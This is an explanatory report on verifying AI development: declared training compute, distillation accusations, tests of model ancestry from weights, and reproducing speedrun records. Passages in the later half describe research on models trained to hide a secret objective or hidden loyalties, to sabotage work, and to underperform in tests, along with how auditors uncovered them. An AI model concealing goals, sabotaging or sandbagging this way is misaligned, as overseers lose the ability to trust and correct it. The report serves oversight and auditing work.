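Alongside its inquiry, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about automated research in August. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said an overall factor above two seemed plausible.

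Using figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the measures Anthropic uses as a leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but readers would probably have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its own estimate implied.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while catastrophic risk is still low. Anthropic is most worried about runaway progress in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, compared with 81-fold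 in the policy's example of doubled progress.

METR had been more critical of the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR agreed then that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

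By early November, Anthropic had said in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. Both views can fit METR's results, since some estimates are above two and others below, and the policy requires only a plausible link to automation.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activity in one place by the time it reaches the threshold, and to have AI search them for security threats, concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to completing all of the safeguards planned for the threshold. If Anthropic has already crossed it, the company may never have collected some of the records that could explain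 how.

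## DeepSeek-V3: checking a surprising model against its declared training

Few outsiders will get the access that METR had at Anthropic. Most have only the model, if its developer releases it, and whatever the developer says about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided both in December 2024, when it published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and a technical report. The report's figures are consistent with each other, but they would be just as consistent if the report had omitted half of the training data and half of the computing. They also can't show whether V3 was trained on American models' answers.

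### A strong model at a low declared cost

DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It said the full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, says R1 matches OpenAI's o1 in reasoning and cost much less to train.

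The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia made it for China because American export controls barred sales of the H100 there. Some American observers doubted that a company with these chips had caught up so cheaply. They suspected that DeepSeek had used chips it could not admit to having, or had trained on the outputs of American models.

DeepSeek could also just have trained the model efficiently. Its report describes several ways of saving computation, such as doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

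### Do the figures fit together?

V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a selection of them at a time. It uses 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token: two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore:

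6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek declared 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia rates the H800 at about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Chips in a large cluster always run well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data. Meta reported 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak for its Llama 3 training, so DeepSeek's rate is ordinary.

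A false declaration could fail this test. If V3 used all 671 billion weights for every token, training it in the declared time would have required about 6,200 trillion operations per second per chip, more than three times the chip's 8-bit peak. An inspector can confirm from the published model that V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, because the model's structure determines that number.

The numbers of tokens and chip-hours are much harder to confirm, because the weights don't record either. If DeepSeek had really used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million chip-hours, and halved both numbers in its report, the calculated rate would still be 340 trillion. The calculation can show that the declared chip-hours are impossibly low for the declared data, but it can't reveal hidden chips if the developer also hides the data they processed.

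### Experiments and failed runs

DeepSeek said that its cost figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also said that the final run went smoothly and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. That doesn't rule out earlier runs that were abandoned. A failed attempt of the same size would have roughly doubled the computing bill without leaving any trace in the final weights.

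These omissions are reasonable in a report about the cost of one model, but they would be a serious problem under an agreement that restricts research, because the excluded experiments are the research it would restrict. A developer could correctly declare every hour of its final run without mentioning the prohibited work. Counting chips more carefully might not help much either, since Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide.

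The declared 5,000 chip-hours of post-training are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek used that stage partly to distil reasoning ability into V3 from one of its own R1-series models. The cost table doesn't list the training of that model separately, so outsiders can't tell how much computing V3's reasoning ability took in total.

### Estimating the compute multiplier

Inspectors can't verify the declared compute from the model, but they might ask whether that amount is enough to explain what the model can do. To answer, they need to know how fast training methods normally improve.

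Researchers can't usually observe this directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they estimate it as the gain in capability that extra compute doesn't account for, much as economists credit rising productivity with any growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore ends up in the estimate.

Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold improvement a year by first subtracting the contribution of compute from the gains of the best models, which left 0.297 points a year on their capability scale. With their average return on compute of 0.168, that gives a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9.

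They excluded distilled models, because a student's own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. But they could exclude only the models they knew were distilled. If some developers distilled in secret, the estimate of normal progress already includes some of the gains an inspector would be trying to detect.

Other methods give quite different answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It tracks the cheapest model so far to reach each level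 of capability, which measures how fast followers can catch up. That may be much faster than the leaders advance.

Even the idea of a single multiplier is doubtful. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The combined gain was also only a little over a third of the product of the separate gains.

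Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more at larger scales. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM, an older type of network, to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million weights, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

This makes a developer's claims hard to test with small experiments. If a company attributes a tenfold gain to a new method and an inspector's experiment finds only a threefold gain, both could be right. Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. If an agreement caps the size of training runs, methods that need ever larger runs will stop producing gains, and compliant developers should improve more slowly than before. A jump of a given size would then be more suspicious than it is now, but nobody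 has measured how much more.

Better data complicates the estimates further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

### How large a gap would be suspicious?

V3 shows how hard it is to set a threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came out five months earlier and, by Meta's account, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. V3 did better on benchmarks, according to *LLMs4All*, with about a twelfth of the compute. The table converts each yearly estimate into the gain an inspector should expect over five months. The bracketed ranges are those given with each estimate.

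| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain in a year | Gain in five months |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (1.8 to 6.4) | 1.5× (1.3 to 2.2) |
| Prices of open models | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 1.6× (1.2 to 2.2) |
| Most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 6× (1 to 50) | 2.1× (1 to 5.1) |
| Cheapest model at each level (MIRI) | about 60× | 5.5× |

Even the highest estimate explains less than half of the 12-fold gap. An inspector who relied on the table would conclude that DeepSeek had used hidden compute or undeclared help from another model.

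That would be a mistake, because the table covers only average progress over time, and developers also differ at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own technology could change the compute needed to reach the same capability by a factor of up to 61. A 12-fold difference between Meta and DeepSeek is well within that range. Meta's model is also a compute-intensive one to compare with, because it uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. Gundlach and colleagues credit the mixture-of-experts design with roughly a twofold saving in compute.

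An inspector who allowed for a 61-fold difference would rarely accuse an efficient developer of cheating, but would miss a lot of real cheating. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, limits training runs to 10^24 operations. A developer could use ten times that many and declare 10^24, and the model's capability would not prove the declaration false. Comparing the model with the same developer's earlier ones should help, because it removes the differences between companies. But the same study also found large performance differences between models from a single developer, so this baseline would be uncertain too.

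### Accusations of distillation

Distillation can make a developer look very efficient, because the chip-hours for training the student model don't include those spent training the teacher. So DeepSeek's declared hours could be correct even if V3 learned a lot from American models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model.

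The evidence came from Anthropic's account and traffic records. Groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not cite any tests of the three companies' models.

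The accusations grew over the year. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek. It also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

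Besides copied answers, Anthropic's records included activity logs of AI research at two Chinese companies. SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba had used it for research on model design. Under a ban on automated research, such logs would be far more direct evidence than a jump in the score of Alibaba's next model, and the company under suspicion could not edit them.

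The teacher's records would not cover everything, though. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. When a developer does that, those records contain the conversations but no requests from the developer. A developer that runs an openly available teacher on its own chips leaves no records with anyone else.

### What the records can't show

Traffic records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers improved its own model. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September, it reported that distillation in its own experiments had produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. This makes the claim plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing checkpoints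 from before and after the training on Claude's answers, and only the accused companies have those checkpoints. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it used the accusations to argue that the controls were working better than they seemed.

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns activity long after DeepSeek released V3, but the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) says DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. The advisory calls the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

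The advisory lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have helped to train the original V3, but the advisory's section on DeepSeek doesn't describe the evidence that they did.

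Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had addressed the suspicions about V3 a year earlier, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose.

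The published model is not enough to determine whether that is true. Testing whether V3's weights derive from another model's would not help, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers without copying its weights. If V3 answered some questions much as GPT-4o does, the cause could be deliberate distillation or accidental training on web pages that contained GPT-4o's answers. DeepSeek's records of how it collected and filtered the data would be much better evidence of which one happened.

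## Reading a model's origin and purpose from its weights

An inspector can sometimes use a model's weights to show that a supposedly new model is a modified version of another company's, even if the developer kept no logs, because training changes the starting values without erasing every trace of them. Weights are much weaker evidence of whether a developer trained a model on answers from another company's model, and DeepSeek-V3's weights can't show whether DeepSeek did this. Weights also hold some information about what a developer recently trained a model to do.

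### The Pangu fingerprint

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen. Upcycling means using an ordinary model's weights as the starting point for a larger mixture-of-experts model, then training it further.

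Their evidence came from the attention weights. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Every layer has four grids of weights for this, called the query, key, value and output matrices. Yoon and colleagues compared two models in five steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in the first layer's query matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
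2. Do the same in every other layer to get a curve from the first layer to the last. Repeat this for the key, value and output matrices.
3. Rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
4. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to the same length by filling in values between the known points.
5. Calculate the correlation between matching curves, which is 1 if they have the same shape and near 0 if they have nothing in common.

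For example, suppose the spread in three successive layers is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in one model and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 in another. The correlation is 1, although every number is different.

For Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query weights, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a wider comparison of 12 models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed very similar when developers had openly built one model from another, as with a version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) and a mixture-of-experts model upcycled from an ordinary Qwen model. The upcycled model is the closest parallel to what Huawei allegedly did.

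### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

Even unrelated models tend to have similar curves, which makes the result less striking. The method assumes fairly smooth curves, and two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate even if nothing else connects the models. Within the Qwen family, whose models share training methods and infrastructure, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu's correlation was only slightly higher, so Huawei might have got a similar curve by using a similar training recipe.

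The main technical criticism of such methods is that they produce a similarity score but leave the user to decide what score is suspicious. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, make this point about several fingerprints, including HonestAGI's. The 12 models in the wider comparison form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models score at least 0.927. Even if 66 unrelated pairs had all scored lower, the true rate of false matches could still be about 4%.

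Zhang and Goldstein report, however, that the fingerprint was 99.6% accurate in a larger test on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting model ancestry. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated models, it caught 99.2% of related ones. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 99. If 0.927 would pass the threshold, that is enough to raise a 5% suspicion to 84%, which would be a good reason to investigate Huawei but weak grounds for a verdict.

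Yoon and colleagues also drew conclusions that their evidence couldn't support. They cited Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, which assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. They accused Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report and wrote that the model's main contributors probably knew, although no pattern in the weights could show what the contributors knew.

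### Huawei's denial and an insider's account

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It added that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. That may be true, but a company could use its own chips to continue training someone else's model. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

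HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, according to a news report on the dispute (Zhang, 2025). Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when it drew on other open-source code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but developers often reuse open code and can use it to run weights they trained themselves.

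An anonymous author claiming to be a Huawei employee then posted an account on GitHub. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that the author accused Huawei of using other companies' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

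Someone inside the company could know things that the weights can't show, such as who decided to use Qwen and whether the team tried to hide it. But an anonymous author is hard to question, and this one could have fitted the story to HonestAGI's analysis, which was already public, so the account is only weak confirmation. Huawei's training logs would have been more useful, if inspectors could trust them. Outsiders don't need the logs to investigate ancestry alone, because they can run stronger tests on the two sets of published weights.

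### Testing whether two models started separately

Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call two models independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if their developers trained them on the same data. Their test relies on the thousands of interchangeable units inside a model's layers. Swapping two units along with all their connections changes the order of the weights in the file but not the model's answers.

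If two models are independent, unit 1 in the first has no reason to resemble unit 1 in the second more than it resembles unit 500. If one model came from the other, the units should still line up. The simplest version of the test measures how similar the two models are, shuffles the units of one of them, and measures again. After 99 random shuffles:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ 100

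If no shuffled copy is as similar as the original, the p-value is 0.01. This is the probability of getting such a close match if the models are independent. The probability that the developer is innocent is a different number, which also depends on the other evidence. Small p-values turn up by chance when inspectors make many comparisons. If an authority checked a new model against 1,000 unrelated ones and treated any p-value of 0.01 or less as a match, it would get about ten false matches.

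Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a faster test that can give much smaller p-values. It matches each unit to its closest counterpart in the other model, checks whether the matches follow the original order, and combines the results from all layers. They tried it on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, and all 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and four models built from it, the p-values were too small for the computer to store. One of the four, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself.

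The test also addresses the doubt about the Pangu fingerprint, which is that similar training might produce similar weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test correctly found no relationship between them. The models' outputs were a much worse guide to ancestry. Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2, but CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

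A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units of a copied model, which takes little compute and leaves every answer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle this. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, which must stay together for the model to work. The test matches the two models' units twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling affects both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The test still worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced part of a layer and retrained it from scratch. It does not give a guaranteed p-value, but its results behaved like p-values across 141 independent pairs.

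Zhang and Goldstein's test compares two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. This rotation is arbitrary for unrelated models, but for related ones it should be close to no rotation or a simple reordering. The test gives the probability of such a close alignment arising by chance as a p-value, and it classified every case in LeaFBench correctly. It can compare models that split text into tokens differently, as Pangu and Qwen do.

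### What access the tests need

| Test | What inspectors need | What it can survive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fingerprint (Yoon and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Fine-tuning and upcycling | Gives no error rate, and may fail on models with under a billion weights |
| Order of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models, which must share an architecture | 750 billion tokens of further training | Shuffling the units defeats it |
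| Double matching (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models, and the means to run them | The same training, shuffling, and retraining part of a layer | The p-value is not guaranteed |
| Embedding alignment (Zhang and Goldstein) | Embeddings of both models, then other weights | Trillions of tokens of further training, and simple shuffling | Some combinations of disguises may escape it |
| Comparison of answers | Permission to ask both models questions | Changes that leave the answers alone | Unrelated models can give nearly identical answers |

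Newer methods have not removed all of these weaknesses. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another test that needs only a model's weights, but says that deliberate disguise, merged models and accidental matches in large collections need further study.

All the tests in the table also need the suspected parent model, which may be secret. In that case, an inspector could ask for a checkpoint from the start of the declared run, when the model could do almost nothing, and test whether the finished model came from it. This might work because *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a model's random starting values leave a fingerprint that lasts through training. A developer might forge such a checkpoint by adding noise to the finished model. An agreement could make this harder by requiring developers to register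 a hash of the early checkpoint before training continues.

Under a treaty, these tests would mainly expose false declarations. If a developer declares a small training run from scratch but started from an existing model, its declared compute leaves out the compute used to train that model. The tests could also clear a developer of suspicion by showing that it caught up by building on a published model, which may have involved no restricted research. Inside a single company, they could check guesses like dprkay's that two of Anthropic's unreleased models came from the same pre-trained models as two public ones.

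None of these tests detects distillation. *modelDNA* (2026) calls it "invisible to weight forensics by construction", and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student model as independent of its teacher.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Researchers have also tried to work out from a finished model what its developer trained it to do. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude the secret objective of pleasing reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. Anthropic taught the model 52 made-up preferences of these graders, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. It then trained the model to hide the objective when people asked about it.

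Four teams that did not know the model's objective tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and it failed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Anthropic had trained it to hide its objective only when it was answering as the assistant, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity.

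The three successful teams had training data as well as the weights, so the experiment does not show that weights alone would have been enough. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests that the data mattered a great deal. When Anthropic gave AI agents the same task, their success depended on searching the training data and using interpretability tools. An inspector who received only a checkpoint could use the tools but not search the data.

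The agents found the objective in 13% of attempts when they worked alone. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Comparing checkpoints before and after fine-tuning

An inspector who has an earlier checkpoint can look for what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice.

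The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each fine-tuned model and its original version. They recorded the activity in the middle layer at the first five tokens of each sample, averaged it over all the samples, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. The difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the difference in two ways. They converted it into the words it most resembled, which for one model fine-tuned on baking included "culinary" and "masterful". They also added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the difference added, it wrote about a cat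 café.

An AI investigator that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The investigator with the results had more trouble with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness in only 30% of cases.

The traces were clear because the training was narrow. When every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that the traces faded quickly when they mixed ordinary text into the training data. With equal amounts of ordinary and narrow text, none of the investigators averaged above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for identifying the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable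 trace.

This is a serious limitation for inspectors because companies usually fine-tune their main models on a wide range of material. A developer with something to hide could also add unrelated text on purpose. The model might then learn the intended material less well, as some models in the study did when Minder and colleagues diluted it.

### What 2026 work added

Kocher and colleagues found a method that outperformed the one by Minder and colleagues at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. It compares the scores that two checkpoints give to every possible next token. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it picks out the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each one appears. About 1,000 samples with 30 positions each are enough.

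They also tried it on an open copy of Anthropic's audit model. A single pass found words connected to at least a third of the 52 made-up preferences, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. These words would help auditors know where to look, but someone who did not already know the preferences could tell only that the training had something to do with chocolate, not what the model had been trained to prefer.

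The method does not require direct access to the weights, so a developer could supply the scores without handing over the model. Inspectors would have to check that the scores came from the right checkpoints. The method also requires both checkpoints to split text into tokens the same way.

Other 2026 studies show that the results depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

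That tool succeeded over 80% of the time when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less when they had learned from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that looked inside the models did worse overall than the best prompting tools. None of the tools compared a model with an earlier checkpoint, so the study does not show how much that would have helped.

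Auditors can work much faster when a model does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher helped by an automated auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest examples were lost when it summarised about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher found those examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

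### Did a person or an AI devise the method?

None of these techniques can show whether a person or an agent made the decisions behind a model. An ancestry test gives the same result whoever decided to build on Qwen, and comparing checkpoints can reveal the subject of the training data but not who chose it.

Kocher and colleagues did find one trace of how the data had been prepared. In a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, their method picked out a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of synthetic documents. Inspectors might sometimes recognize from such quirks that a developer had used AI-written training data. That would not show that an AI had designed the training, since human researchers often use AI-written data too.

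Comparing checkpoints could still help enforce a ban on automated research. If fine-tuning mainly raised the scores of words about training neural networks, the developer may have been preparing the model to do AI research. Inspectors would then have a reason to ask for the logs of what the model did next. But the developer could also have used that training data for an innocent purpose, such as building a coding assistant for its human researchers.

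### Why a failed test doesn't set an upper bound

Inspectors enforcing a capability cap need to know what a model can't do, but a low test score may only reflect poor elicitation. Models can also underperform in tests, and auditors cannot yet reliably detect when they do.

A low score can understate what a model can do. Anthropic's auditing agents succeeded 13% of the time when tested one at a time. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the rate to 42% without changing the model's weights. Someone may find a better arrangement, so 42% is not an upper bound either.

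Repeating a test can rule out a high success rate, but only under the conditions of that test. If a model fails 300 separate attempts at a research task, an inspector can be about 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). One success may be enough for a developer who can check the results automatically, for instance by running each proposed training method.

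The methods described here for examining weights can detect a shared ancestor or a narrow subject of training, but they do not yet measure how well a model could perform under the best conditions. An agreement that caps capability would therefore need to set its threshold well below the level that worries its members. Inspectors would also have to retest old checkpoints as elicitation improves, because a model that was under the cap one year could exceed it the next with the same weights.

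## Training-speed records: testing a research advance by running its code

An inspector can test which part of a training method improves a model by running the training code, changing one part, running it again and measuring the difference. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, have been checking each other's claims this way since 2024. Inspectors can rarely identify the cause of an improvement from the finished model alone, because its weights reflect every choice the developer made.

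### How the contest works

The rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) fix almost everything except the training recipe. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same stream of text from FineWeb, a public dataset. Their score is the time it takes to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on text held back for testing. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

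The target comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That took 45 minutes.

| Date | Record | Speed relative to the start | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× | Starting code |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× | Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9× | FlexAttention, newly released software for attention |
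| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15× | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | Dozens of mostly small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× | Several changes, including a large table of short token sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× | Hints from a lookup table |

The last time comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages in the table, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain came from stock phrases and other routine text.

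The table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the model in the early 2025 record trained on. So an inspector who confirmed the 6.7 seconds would still have to decide whether Brunborg had found a better training method or a fast way to use more text.

### Timing the old and new recipes

Suppose a developer says that a new recipe trains models faster. An inspector with the code could test this in four steps:

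1. Run the old and new recipes on the same machine, with the same versions of all other software.
2. Repeat both with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting weights.
3. Check that both reach the target loss, then divide the old recipe's average time by the new one's.
4. Remove the changes one at a time to find out which of them produced the gain.

A record from early 2026, which METR uses to explain the contest's timing, shows why the first step matters. The previous record was 86.10 seconds, but on the new contestant's machine the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The new code was therefore 0.52 seconds faster on the same machine, a ratio of 86.74 ÷ 86.22, or 1.006, even though its time was 0.12 seconds longer than the published record. The contest's maintainer subtracts the 0.52 seconds from the old record, which makes the new one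 85.58 seconds.

Software versions can matter more than that. One 2025 record came solely from upgrading PyTorch, the public software that runs the training, which cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds. Earlier that year, a change in the timing rules had added about four seconds to the time of an otherwise unchanged recipe.

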